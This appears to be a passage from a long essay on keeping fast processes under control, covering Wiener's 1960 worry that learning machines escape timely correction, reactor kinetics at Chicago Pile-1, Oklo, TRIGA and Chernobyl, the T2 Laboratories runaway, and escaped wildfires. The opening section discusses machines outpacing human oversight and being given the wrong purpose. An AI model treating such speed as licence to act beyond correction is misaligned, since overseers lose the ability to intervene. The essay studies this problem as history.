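Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, applied this concern about timing to machines. He argued that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it is going about it, so that criticism comes too late to be useful. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. Wiener was disputing a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, which many took to mean that people could step in and change a machine's operation whenever they liked. To prevent disasters, he said, people's understanding of their machines has to keep pace with the machines' performance.

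Wiener's most original point is that people may have a working off switch and not know, until too late, that they should use it. He compares them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because their brains don't receive information about the muscles' position. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner gets into trouble purely because his information is late. The factory isn't a runaway in the sense used above, since it can make the same number of bottles every day.

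Wiener thought learning made the problem worse. Checkers programs adjusted how they weighed positions by reviewing past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that they had escaped from their maker's "completely effective control". That overstates the case, because the programmer could still switch the machine off, but he could no longer predict its moves well enough to win.

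Wiener argued that if people can't intervene once a fast machine has started, they must be sure beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, notes that Stuart Russell has since returned to these observations in his own work on AI. The danger arises when the machine has the wrong purpose and people can't correct it in time. Either problem alone does limited harm. The machine doesn't need a will for this to happen. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said the danger of machines getting the upper hand was "essentially intellectual laziness" on the part of people.

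Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. His main argument, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, is that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic", and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he says, it puts out nothing that people have not put in. Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. Samuel says that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too. Searle later made much the same claim, that a killer robot's motive would belong to its programmer.

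Samuel's reply has some force against Wiener's darker passages, which compare machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters. It is much weaker against the argument about speed. Even if Samuel could trace every bottle in the warehouse to an instruction the owner approved, the owner would still be bankrupt. Both repricing programs also followed their sellers' instructions exactly. Samuel's principle settles who is responsible for the result, but not whether anyone can stop it in time. Samuel does allow for subsidiary intentions, but Wiener could still object that a programmer who writes the rules may not foresee what a machine will derive from them.

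Samuel had not changed his mind when he wrote comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani (Samuel, 1981). He called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession" that events had shown to be largely unjustified, and complained that people were blaming the computer for human failings. He also praised the computer for being a million times faster than the brain, which is the premise of Wiener's argument. Two decades without the disasters Wiener feared are some evidence for Samuel's view. But Samuel also wrote that the automatic factory, as Wiener had imagined it, was still not fully realised, so industry had not yet properly tested the bottle example.

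## What do nuclear chain reactions and chemical reactors show?

Wiener's bottle factory was hypothetical, but since the 1940s engineers have run real processes that can outpace people. The reaction in a nuclear reactor could multiply thousands of times in a second, yet operators hold it steady for months. Chemical plants run reactions that speed up as they get hotter. Neither uranium nor sodium has goals, so reactors can help show what keeps a fast process under control when nothing opposes the people in charge.

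### Fission and the late neutrons

Fission begins when a free neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom. The nucleus splits into two fragments, which fly apart and heat the fuel, and it releases two or three new neutrons. Each of these may split another nucleus, escape from the reactor or be absorbed by another material. Slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235, so most reactors contain a *moderator*, such as water or graphite, that slows neutrons down. They also have control rods, which absorb neutrons. Pulling the rods out raises *k* and pushing them in lowers it.

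A fission releases about 2.4 neutrons on average. If one of them causes another fission and the rest are lost, *k* is exactly 1 and the power stays level. Engineers call this state *critical*, and it is how a reactor normally runs.

To raise the power, operators have to let *k* exceed 1 for a while. Suppose they raise it to 1.001 in a reactor where each neutron lasts about 0.0001 seconds before it causes a fission or goes to waste. Engineers measure growth by the reactor *period*, the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7:

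period = time per generation ÷ (*k* − 1) = 0.0001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.1 seconds

At that rate the power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second, and no operator could respond in time.

What makes reactors manageable is that about 0.65% of the neutrons arrive late. Most neutrons are *prompt*, which means that they leave the nucleus as it splits. The *delayed* ones come from certain radioactive fragments, which release a neutron only when they decay. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, a training text from the US Department of Energy, gives an average delay of 12.5 seconds for uranium-235 and concludes that control would not be possible without these neutrons. Including them raises the average time per generation to

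0.9935 × 0.0001 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.081 seconds

which is about 800 times as long. With *k* at 1.001, the period becomes about 81 seconds. A more exact formula, which treats prompt and delayed neutrons separately, gives 69 seconds. Either way, operators have over a minute where they would otherwise have had a tenth of a second.

These few delayed neutrons make such a difference because the reaction can't grow without them when *k* is only slightly above 1. At *k* = 1.001, the prompt neutrons alone have a multiplication factor of 1.001 × 0.9935, or 0.9945. Any chain of prompt neutrons therefore dies out, and the reaction can grow only once the delayed neutrons appear. If *k* rises above about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and the delay no longer provides protection. A reactor at this second threshold is called *prompt critical*.

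| *k* | Multiplication factor of prompt neutrons alone | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.9945 | 69 seconds |
| 1.003 | 0.9965 | 15 seconds |
| 1.005 | 0.9985 | 4 seconds |
| 1.0075 | 1.0010 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1.01 | 1.0034 | 0.03 seconds |

The whole table covers a change in *k* of less than 1%. An operator who has seen a reactor respond a little faster at 1.003 than at 1.001 could easily misjudge how it would respond at 1.0075. In a training text, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculates a more extreme case, with *k* about 1.2% above 1 and a shorter time per generation. Power would grow by a factor of 485 million in a tenth of a second if nothing stopped it.

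### Crossing the threshold on purpose

Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, to push *k* past 1. *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946) tells the story largely from the recollections of scientists who took part.

The team could predict the threshold from neutron counts. A pile with *k* below 1 multiplies the neutrons from a source by 1/(1 − *k*), so the count shows how close the pile is to critical. If the count rises from 10 to 20 and then to 50 times what the source alone would give, *k* has risen from 0.9 to 0.95 and then to 0.98. The inverse of that multiple, 1 − *k*, falls from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.02, and it reaches zero when *k* reaches 1. By plotting this inverse as the pile grows, physicists can predict the critical size while safely below it.

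Work on such undersized piles began in 1941. By July 1942, according to ChemTeam's *The First Atomic File*, the team had measured enough to choose a design for a pile that could go critical. On December 2, the physicists drew the last control rod out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, and Fermi compared it with his calculation before ordering the next. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that he was so sure the next withdrawals would make the pile go critical that he stopped for lunch. That afternoon the count kept climbing instead of levelling off, and the team later pushed the rods back in.

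The pile stood under the stands of a sports field in the middle of the university campus. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says the scientists could not be sure they could control the reaction, although the site was chosen only after Fermi gave assurances that an accident was very unlikely. When asked what he would do if something went wrong, Fermi said he would walk away "leisurely". This was less reckless than it sounds, because delayed neutrons slow the reaction so that, with *k* only just above 1, the power takes a minute or more to grow appreciably. This protection depended on *k* staying close to 1, so it made sense to move a rod in small steps.

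### When heat slows the reaction

People controlled Chicago Pile-1 by watching the neutron count and moving the rods. About 1.8 billion years ago, nuclear reactors ran at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, without anyone to control them. The chemist Paul Kuroda had predicted in 1956 that a rich uranium deposit could start a chain reaction on its own, and in 1972 French investigators found evidence that this had happened at Oklo. Uranium-235 normally makes up 0.72% of natural uranium, but the ore from Oklo contained only 0.4–0.5%, because fission had used up the rest. *Fundamental constants* (2024) counts sixteen such reactors and estimates their power at 10 to 50 kilowatts, about as much as a small car engine.

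Such a reactor could not start today. *Neutron Moderation in the Oklo Natural Reactor* gives 0.838 as the highest *k* that any uniform mixture of water and present-day natural uranium can reach. But uranium-235 decays faster than the more common uranium-238, so the ore contained a larger share of it in the past. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) puts that share at 3.7% when the reactor ran. The deposit was also large enough to keep many neutrons from escaping, it contained few materials that absorb them, and water seeping through it acted as the moderator.

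The water also stopped the reaction from running away. As fission heated the ore, the water expanded and some of it left. With less water, fewer neutrons slowed down enough to cause fission, and *k* fell. *Natural Nuclear Reactor Oklo and Variation of Fundamental Constants Part 1* describes heating that drove water out until *k* equaled 1. If the ore cooled, water returned and *k* rose. This negative feedback took effect long before the reaction ran out of uranium.

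The reactors may also have switched on and off. *Oklo reactors and implications for nuclear science* (2014) describes a proposal that all the water boiled away, which stopped the reaction until the rock cooled and water seeped back in. Kuroda estimated from the unusual mixture of xenon in the ore that each cooling period lasted about two and a half hours. Published estimates of the reactors' lifetime range from a few hundred thousand to a few million years. *Direct Test of the Time-Independence of Fundamental Nuclear Constants* puts the total energy at 15,000 megawatt-years, which would take 300,000 to 1.5 million years to release at 10 to 50 kilowatts.

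By this report's definition, nobody lost control at Oklo, because nobody was responsible for the reaction. But the reaction stayed within narrow limits for longer than modern humans have existed, so a process with no operator need not run away. Whether it runs away depends on how *k* changes as the process grows.

Engineers have built the same kind of feedback into a research reactor called TRIGA (Training, Research, Isotopes, General Atomics), where it acts much faster. Its fuel rods are an alloy of uranium, zirconium and hydrogen, and the hydrogen is the moderator. Because the moderator is inside the fuel, the two heat up together. Hot hydrogen is worse at slowing neutrons, so *k* falls steeply and immediately as the temperature rises. *Characterization of the TRIGA Mark II reactor full-power steady state* (2015) calls this a large, prompt negative coefficient.

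The effect is so reliable that operators deliberately make the reactor prompt critical. At the University of Mainz in Germany, they start at low power and use compressed air to shoot a control rod out of the core. *TRIGA-SPEC* (2008) reports that power peaks at 250 megawatts, 2,500 times the reactor's normal 100 kilowatts, in a pulse that lasts 30 milliseconds. The pulse's own heat then brings *k* back down. The fuel survives because the pulse releases only roughly 7.5 megajoules, about what the reactor releases in 75 seconds at normal power. Physicists at Mainz use the bursts of neutrons for experiments, and *A neutron trigger detector for pulsed reactor neutron sources* (2023) is about how to start an experiment at the right moment.

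No person could stop such a pulse, since 30 milliseconds is much shorter than human reaction time. But the operators still control it, because they decide when it happens and know roughly how large it will be. They made this possible beforehand by choosing a fuel that responds faster than the reaction grows.

Negative feedback can make a process oscillate instead of settling smoothly. *Numerical simulation of non-steady state neutron kinetics of the TRIGA Mark II* (2013) finds that after someone moves a control rod in a TRIGA reactor, the power swings around a new level before settling there. The swings are larger when the fuel is much hotter than the coolant.

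### Chernobyl

Boiling stopped the reaction at Oklo by removing the moderator, but at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, it strengthened the reaction. Unit 4 was an RBMK, a reactor with graphite as its moderator and water as its coolant. Water absorbs some neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer because it is much less dense. When the water boiled, the graphite kept slowing neutrons and more of them were available to cause fission, so *k* rose.

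This effect could be very large. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the agency's safety advisers revised their first report on the disaster, cites later calculations for an RBMK with partly used fuel. Losing all the coolant would have raised *k* by four to five times the share of delayed neutrons. An increase equal to that share is enough to make a critical reactor prompt critical. According to the design documents, boiling would instead lower *k*. In normal operation, other effects of heat outweighed the effect of boiling, so a rise in power still reduced *k* overall.

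On April 25, 1986, the operators began reducing power for a safety test of whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down after a power cut. The controller of the Kiev power grid asked them to wait, so the reactor stayed at half power for about 11 hours. At 00:28 the next morning, an operator was switching from one automatic control system to another when the power fell from about 500 megawatts of heat to 30 or less, for reasons investigators did not establish.

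Low power let xenon-135, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, build up, so the operators had to pull out more and more control rods to keep the reaction going. They got the power back up to only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700, and decided to run the test anyway. By then the rods still in the core were equivalent to 8 fully inserted ones, but the rules required at least 15. With so few rods in place, boiling had a much stronger effect on *k*, enough to outweigh everything that normally opposed it. The incoming water was also only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power would produce a lot of steam.

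The operators probably didn't know how few rods they had. The equipment that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes to go through its measurements. Engineers calculated the figure of 8 after the accident, at another power station, from data saved on magnetic tape. The operators also thought the minimum of 15 was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. Nobody had told them that going below it could reverse the reactor's feedback.

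The test started at 01:23:04. Four of the eight pumps slowed, and water flow fell by 10–15% over the next 35 seconds. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA reprinted, concluded that nothing in this period required anyone to step in. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, but the commission could not establish why.

The button sent the control rods down into the core, which would take 18 seconds. A length of graphite hung below each rod, and when the rod was fully out, there was 1.25 metres of water in the channel below the graphite. As the rods started to move, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. The water had been absorbing neutrons just where the reaction was easiest to set off, so for the first few seconds the shutdown system raised *k* in the lower part of the reactor. Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, alarms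 showed that power had passed 530 megawatts and was rising fast. Six seconds after that, a signal indicated that a fuel channel had burst. The damage jammed the rods about halfway down.

Even a well-designed rod would have been slow for an accident that took nine seconds. The outcome would also have been hard to predict. According to one calculation in the commission's report, total power after six and a half seconds could be 31 or 64 times its initial level, depending on small differences in how the power was spread through the core at the start.

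The IAEA's advisers say nobody knows for certain what started the surge. They think steam contributed as the flow fell, and that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". They add that a pump failure or a broken pipe could have set off much the same accident in a reactor in that state. In 1986, they accepted a Soviet account that blamed the operators almost entirely. In their later report, they put more weight on the design and withdrew several of the accusations, including the claim that the rules forbade running below 700 megawatts. They still criticised the operators for changing the test plan on the spot.

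This dispute is about how much of the blame belongs to designers and how much to operators. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983. The chief designer informed the other plants and said he would correct it, but did not. Three years before the accident, people knew enough to prevent it, so the delay in correcting the fault mattered more than the 18 seconds.

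### Thermal runaway in a chemical reactor

Many chemical reactions release heat, and almost all of them go faster when they are hotter. The heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat. This loop is similar to the one in a nuclear chain reaction, although it has no generations to count. A plant keeps such a reaction steady by cooling the vessel, usually with water in a jacket around it.

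As a rule of thumb, a reaction's speed doubles with every 10°C rise, so heat production grows roughly exponentially with temperature. Cooling grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant. Suppose the reaction produces 20 kilowatts at 40°C, and the coolant, at 20°C, removes 2 kilowatts for every degree of difference.

| Temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed | What happens next |
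|---|---|---|---|
| 40°C | 20 kW | 40 kW | Cools |
| 50°C | 40 kW | 60 kW | Cools |
| 60°C | 80 kW | 80 kW | Balanced |
| 70°C | 160 kW | 100 kW | Heats up |
| 80°C | 320 kW | 120 kW | Heats up faster |

Below 60°C the mixture cools until it settles at about 23°C, where the two rates are also equal. Above 60°C it gets hotter until the chemicals run out, the vessel bursts or someone intervenes. So 60°C is a point of no return for this cooling system. The balance there is unstable, like that of a ball on top of a hill, because any small change in temperature grows.

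Weaker cooling lowers the point of no return. If a blocked pipe halves the cooling to 1 kilowatt per degree, the point of no return falls from 60°C to 40°C. A mixture at 50°C, which was safely cooling before the blockage, will now run away. If the cooling falls below about 0.94 kilowatts per degree, the mixture produces heat faster than the cooling removes it at every temperature, so it will run away whatever temperature it starts at.

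Size matters for a similar reason. A reaction produces heat throughout a vessel's volume, but the heat escapes through the surface. A vessel ten times as wide, deep and tall holds a thousand times as much but has only a hundred times the surface. A reaction that is harmless in a laboratory flask can therefore be dangerous in a factory.

### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a company of 12 people in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive using a process with all these features. Its reactor exploded on December 19, 2007. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) traced the causes in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009).

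The first step of the process was to heat sodium metal with two organic liquids. At 99°C, when the sodium had melted, the operator would start the mixer. At about 149°C he would turn off the heating, because the reaction produced enough heat to keep warming the mixture. At about 182°C he would start the cooling by letting water into a jacket around the vessel, where it boiled and carried heat away as steam.

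That day, on the company's 175th batch, the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague phone the two owners about a cooling problem. They came back to the site, and one of them, a chemical engineer, looked at the reactor, told an employee he expected a fire, waved people away and returned to the control room. At 1:33 pm the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed him, the operator and two other employees, and injured 32 people, 28 of whom worked at neighbouring businesses. Debris landed up to a mile away.

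The explosion destroyed the evidence of exactly what had failed. The CSB ruled out contamination, wrong ingredients and excessive heating, and concluded that only a loss of cooling could explain what happened. A single fault could have caused it, such as a stuck valve, a blocked pipe or mineral scale in the jacket. The plant had no backup cooling supply that the operator could turn on quickly. Earlier operating instructions had covered a loss of cooling, but the version in use that day did not.

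When the CSB repeated the recipe in a sealed test cell, it found a second reaction. The intended reaction took place at around 177°C, but above 199°C the sodium also began to react with the solvent, which released far more energy. The pressure rose at about 2,200 bar a minute, and the cell burst. The reactor had a rupture disc, a thin plate that breaks to release pressure before the vessel fails, and employees said it was set to break at about 28 bar. At the rate in the test, the pressure would rise from 28 bar to the vessel's rated limit of 41 bar in less than half a second. The CSB concluded that a disc set at 28 bar, however large, was unlikely to save the reactor once the second reaction had started. A disc the same size as the installed one but set at about 5 bar probably would have saved it, because it would have opened during the first reaction and let the liquid boil off and carry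 the heat away.

The owners had tested the process, but not in conditions that would have revealed the danger. One of them, a chemist, ran about 110 batches in a one-litre flask that needed no cooling. He said he never went above 193°C, about six degrees below the point where the second reaction begins. The factory's reactor held about 9,300 litres, so if it had the same shape as the flask, it had only about one twenty-first as much surface per litre.

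There were warnings in the factory too. Three of the first ten full-size batches got unexpectedly hot, and one of them was an uncontrolled runaway. The company changed the recipe each time and carried on, then made its batches a third larger in 2005. It completed 133 batches at the larger size before the explosion. These mostly showed that the process was safe while the cooling worked, though the owners must have seen them as good evidence that it was safe in general. The CSB named the company's failure to recognise the runaway hazard as the root cause. Mistakes of this kind were not rare. The board had earlier counted 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals in the United States between 1980 and mid-2001, which killed 108 people. It attributed about a third of the accidents to runaway reactions.

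The only goals in both disasters were people's. The operators at Chernobyl wanted to finish a test that was already late, and T2 wanted to meet growing demand. The outcomes depended on whether heat slowed the reaction or sped it up, and whether a correction could take effect in time. Engineers can settle both in advance, and their solutions tend to last. After 1986, the Soviet authorities stopped operators from pulling RBMK control rods all the way out, doubled the minimum number of rods in the core and added fixed absorbers. Uranium does not adapt to such measures, so they should keep working equally well as long as people maintain them.

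## What do wildfires show?

Reactor engineers can choose a fuel that slows its own reaction, but firefighters have to deal with whatever has grown on the land. Fire crews usually have much more time to act than reactor operators do, often hours or days, yet they have lost control even of fires that they lit themselves or chose to let burn.

### How a fire spreads

A plant catches fire only after heat has driven off its water and broken down some of the dry material into flammable gas. A wildfire spreads because its flames do this to the plants in front of them. Its speed depends on the fuel, the weather and the slope. When the air turns dry, dead grass and pine needles dry out within hours, while thick logs take weeks. Wind supplies oxygen and bends the flames towards unburned plants. An upward slope also brings unburned plants closer to the flames. By a common rule of thumb, a fire's speed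 doubles with every 10 degrees of upward slope.

On uniform ground in a steady wind, a fire's front advances at a constant speed, so its perimeter grows in proportion to time and its area in proportion to time squared. Each doubling takes longer than the last, unlike in a chain reaction, which doubles at fixed intervals. Embers can change this pattern because hot air carries burning bark and twigs ahead of the front, where they start *spot fires* that can throw embers of their own.

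Embers also make barriers unreliable, since a burning twig can fly over a road that stops flames on the ground. In June 2026, a fire near the border between Utah and Colorado spread nearly 7½ miles in less than four hours and killed four firefighters. Federal investigators, quoted in KSL's *'You can't land where we're at'*, wrote that local fire managers had never experienced fires crossing natural barriers the way they did that day.

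### When crews can't attack the front

In 1959 George Byram, a researcher at the US Forest Service, published a formula for how much heat each metre of a fire's front releases:

intensity = heat yield × fuel consumed × rate of spread

With heat yield in kilojoules per kilogram, fuel in kilograms per square metre and speed in metres per second, the result is in kilowatts per metre. Suppose the fuel yields 18,000 kJ/kg. A fire that burns 1 kg/m² and advances at 0.1 m/s has an intensity of

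18,000 × 1 × 0.1 = 1,800 kW/m

If it burns 2 kg/m² and advances at 0.5 m/s, the intensity is

18,000 × 2 × 0.5 = 18,000 kW/m

The National Wildfire Coordinating Group, which sets common standards for American fire agencies, publishes thresholds for what crews can do at the *head* of a fire, its fastest-moving edge. The table converts them to metric units.

| Intensity | Typical flame length | What works at the head |
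|---|---|---|
| Below about 350 kW/m | Under 1.2 m | Crews with hand tools |
| 350–1,700 kW/m | 1.2–2.4 m | Bulldozers, fire engines and aircraft |
| 1,700–3,500 kW/m | 2.4–3.4 m | Probably nothing |
| Above 3,500 kW/m | Over 3.4 m | Nothing |

The first fire is slightly too intense for machines to stop its head, and the second is about five times the highest threshold. But the second fire advances at only 1.8 kilometres an hour, well below walking pace, so a person on open ground could walk away from it even though no crew could stop it. The limit for hand crews is much lower. If a fire burns 1 kg of fuel per square metre, they can't work at its head once it advances faster than about 70 metres an hour.

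In the earlier comparison of growth and response, responders could handle a process up to a certain size. A fire must also be mild enough for them to approach. Adding more people with shovels doesn't help if the heat keeps them all too far away to dig. Crews therefore tend to start at the rear and work forward along the sides, which burn the same fuel but advance more slowly and so release less heat.

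### What "contained" means

Crews mostly control a large fire indirectly. They clear a strip down to bare soil, or use a road or river, and remove the fuel between that line and the fire, often by burning it. FireRescue1's *Firefighters use 'dragon eggs' to slow spread of Calif. wildfire* (2026) describes crews near Big Sur who burned fuel this way at a fire of more than 19,000 acres, partly with small incendiary balls dropped from drones. After removing the fuel, crews wait for the weather to change. Lunder (2026) warned in *The Plaskett Fire's Got Potential* that if another fire on California's Central Coast became established in the roadless country to its south, only major rain would put it out any time soon.

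Fire services call a fire *contained* when crews have completed a line around it and its spot fires that they can reasonably expect to stop the spread. They call it *controlled* when crews have also burned out the fuel next to the line and cooled the hot spots that threaten it, so the line should hold in any foreseeable conditions. A contained or controlled fire may still be burning. When officials declared the Dragon Bravo Fire at the Grand Canyon fully contained in September 2025, fuel deep inside its perimeter was still burning, according to FOX Weather's *Dragon Bravo Fire in Grand Canyon 100% contained*.

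Fire bulletins give containment as a percentage of the perimeter, so the figure can fall while crews make progress. My Radio Place's *Dragon Bravo Fire 7/24 Morning Update* (2025) listed the Dragon Bravo Fire at 23,082 acres and 26% contained. Twelve days later, the U.S. Forest Service's *Dragon Bravo Fire Daily Update* (2025) listed it at 126,445 acres and 13%. If the fire kept roughly the same shape, its perimeter grew about 2.3-fold. Crews would then have had slightly more finished line in August than in July, but the perimeter would have grown faster than the line.

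### Hermits Peak

On April 6, 2022, the US Forest Service lit a planned burn in the mountains of northern New Mexico. The burn was meant to thin the forest and so reduce the risk that an intense wildfire would foul its streams with ash. Those streams supply drinking water to about 17,000 people in and around Las Vegas, New Mexico. The burn escaped and became part of the largest wildfire in the state's history. The agency's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the day.

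Staff were under pressure to catch up. A government shutdown, the pandemic and a court order about the Mexican spotted owl had delayed this work for years. In March, staff had cancelled burns because of high winds and damp fuel. On April 6 a crew was available, the smoke would disperse well, and the forecast was within the plan's limits, though near the upper end.

The forecast was also for much drier air in the afternoon. Snow the weekend before had made people think the fuel was moist, but the winter had been dry and a hot, windy spell had followed the snow. Some of the crew thought the dry conditions made the burn riskier but accepted the assignment, according to the Rio Rancho Observer's *Findings in fire report 'incredibly disturbing'*.

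At 11:34 the crew lit a test fire on a knoll, where they could easily put it out because there was little heavy fuel. With so little heavy fuel, the knoll was a poor test of the rest of the site. Contractors preparing the fire line had earlier dragged cut branches at least 20 metres into the burn area and left them in heavy concentrations, in places under trees. The burn boss, the person in charge, declared the test fire a success an hour after it was lit.

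| Time | Relative humidity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 30% | Crews got into place for the test fire |
| 13:00 | 22% | Crews extended the burn and reported a small spot fire at 13:35 |
| 14:00 | 23% | Trees went up in flames, and a larger spot fire started at about 14:26 |
| 15:00 | 18% | Crews had surrounded that spot fire; they paused ignition, then resumed at about 15:45 |
| 16:00 | 10% | About a dozen spot fires were burning |

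At 14:39 the burn boss told dispatchers that his crews should be able to hold the larger spot fire, and they did. They lost control between about 15:55, when they stopped lighting new fire, and 16:20, when he pulled everyone back. During that time, one of his supervisors reported that spot fires were crossing the line faster than the crews there could catch them. At 16:30 the fire ran uphill through the treetops, and at 16:38 the district ranger declared it a wildfire.

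The review team found that the staff had followed their approved plan, but the plan described the forest inaccurately, leaving out the fuel types that best matched the thinned trees and cut branches. It required crews that could build more than 22.8 chains (about 460 metres) of fire line an hour. The reviewers calculated that stopping an escape would take at least 48 chains an hour on the most optimistic assumptions, because crews have to build line along both sides of a fire. The backup crews were at a training event in Taos when the burn boss asked for them.

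A second planned burn in the same forest escaped that month. Crews had lit piles of logs in January, when snow lay on the ground. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Gallinas Canyon Pile Prescribed Burn Declared Wildfire Review 2022* describes how the fire smouldered underground through several snowstorms, resurfaced in April as the Calf Canyon Fire and merged with the Hermits Peak Fire. Wildfire Today's *US Forest Service to resume prescribed fires* puts the combined damage at more than 341,000 acres (1,380 square kilometres) and 903 structures. Crews took four months to contain the merged fire, according to AZPM's *Grand Canyon blaze shows how managing a fire can go suddenly sideways* (2025).

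Planned burns rarely escape. The U.S. Forest Service's *National Prescribed Fire Program Review* (2022) says that 99.84% of its roughly 4,500 planned burns a year go according to plan, which leaves about seven that don't. ABC News' *Review of prescribed fires finds gaps in key areas* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 43 escapes in 50,000 projects between 2012 and 2021, or about four a year. A burn can depart from its plan without escaping, which may explain some of the difference. These figures put the escape rate somewhere between one in 600 and one in 1,200.

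But the rate is a poor guide to the damage. According to The Durango Herald, escaped burns covered roughly 385,000 acres of New Mexico in 2022. The Forest Service deliberately burns about 1.3 million acres nationwide in a typical year. Thousands of successful burns are good evidence about ordinary days but weak evidence about the worst ones, as were the 133 batches that T2 completed before its reactor exploded.

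### Dragon Bravo

Lightning started the Dragon Bravo Fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon on July 4, 2025. Park officials thought a small fire would help by clearing dry fuel and nourishing the soil, according to Firehouse's *How a 'Good Fire' in Grand Canyon, AZ, Exploded into Raging Inferno* (2025). On July 6 the park's superintendent, Ed Keable, chose a strategy called "confine and contain". Crews would use natural or built barriers to keep the fire inside a set area instead of trying to put it out completely.

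The Department of the Interior's *2025 Dragon Bravo Fire Significant Wildland Fire Review* (2026) found that the park reaffirmed this decision on July 9 and July 11, with no record that anyone had reassessed whether it could still work. Meanwhile, the fire had crossed a road meant to hold it. The plan didn't fully cover the lodge, cabins and staff housing on the rim, which the fire increasingly threatened.

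The weather was also a warning sign. The park's fire plan listed four critical thresholds: a temperature above 70°F (21°C), humidity below 15%, wind above 10 miles an hour and gusts above 15. On July 10, conditions passed three of them and the wind speed was two miles an hour short of the fourth, according to reporters interviewed in KNAU's *Arizona Republic report alleges mismanagement of Dragon Bravo Fire* (2025). The park and its partners evacuated about 500 visitors that day because a different fire threatened the highway, as Keable noted in *Grand Canyon National Park Updates* (2025).

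On July 11 a weather front brought strong northwest winds, and the fire jumped several containment lines, according to the Kaibab National Forest's *Dragon Bravo Fire Burned Area Summary* (2025). Keable was at a meeting in Flagstaff and believed the fire was still growing slowly. KJZZ's *Federal investigation* (2026) reports that he had not spoken to the commander on the ground and did not learn until he returned that the fire had forced people to evacuate. Firefighters asked that day for permission to drop fire retardant, but the request reached him through unofficial channels and he thought it was for the coming days. When someone clarified the request on July 13, he approved it immediately, but the lodge had already burned down.

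Keable was in the same position as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, who could have stopped production but didn't know he needed to. Crews on the rim had the information and started trying to put the fire out on July 12, a day before the official strategy changed. They worked without the retardant, and at times with little or no tactical direction.

The fire burned 145,504 acres (about 590 square kilometres) and destroyed 114 structures. Fighting it cost $141 million, and crews did not fully contain it until September 29.

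The National Park Service blamed a sudden wind shift that far exceeded the forecast, according to ABC15's *NPS defends the handling of 'Dragon Bravo' Fire*. The Interior Department's reviewers accepted that drought and extreme fire behaviour contributed, but considered weak leadership, preparation and coordination more important. They called many of the problems foreseeable and preventable. *Federal review faults leadership failures in Grand Canyon fire that destroyed lodge* (Montoya Bryan, 2026) quotes the department's own fire service as saying that "hindsight is always clearer than real-time decision making".

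That is a fair caution about the wind shift, because it may well have been hard to predict. It is less convincing as a defence of what was done in the days before, because anyone could compare the weather on July 10 with the park's own thresholds. Nobody can be sure that a different decision that day would have saved the lodge. But more crews were available elsewhere in the country, and the reviewers found that the people in charge had ordered too few early on.

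### Does putting out fires make later fires worse?

Frequent mild fires once cleared needles, brush and young trees from many dry pine forests in the American West. If crews put out every small fire, this material builds up. A fire that burns twice as much fuel while spreading at the same speed is twice as intense, according to Byram's formula. Young trees also let flames climb from the ground into the treetops. So people can put out almost every small fire and, as a result, face large ones that they can't approach.

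The forest around Hermits Peak fits this account. The Forest Service's reviewers say that about a century of suppression had made its pine stands more prone to severe fires. Parts of the burn area had 700 to 1,000 trees per acre before crews thinned them. The Grand Canyon offers some evidence that managing fuels makes fires less severe. The park had managed its fuels for years, and the National Park Service's *Dragon Bravo Fire BAER Executive Summary* found that only 1% of the burned park land burned at high severity, against 68% at low severity. It partly credits that work. But the agency was judging its own policy, and the figures don't include a comparable forest without such management.

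The effect also varies with vegetation. In a 1999 paper in *Science*, Jon Keeley and two colleagues examined fire records from California's shrublands and found no sign that suppression had made large fires more common. Natural fires in shrublands tend to be infrequent and intense, so crews have fewer mild fires to put out.

Climate accounts for another large share of the change. John Abatzoglou and Park Williams estimated in 2016 that human-caused warming had nearly doubled the area of western American forest that burned between 1984 and 2015, so suppression can't be the only cause of the growth in fires. Extra fuel may still have a large effect, because it matters most when it is dry enough to burn.

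Suppression can make the average fire worse even without extra fuel. Crews catch most fires in mild weather and miss some in extreme weather, so the fires that grow large are mostly the extreme ones. Mark Kreider and colleagues simulated this bias in 2024 and found that over a human lifetime it could increase fire severity more than either fuel build-up or climate change alone. Unlike bacteria that survive a drug, fires that escape pass nothing on to later fires, so this selection doesn't make fires better at escaping.

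### A fire without a strategy

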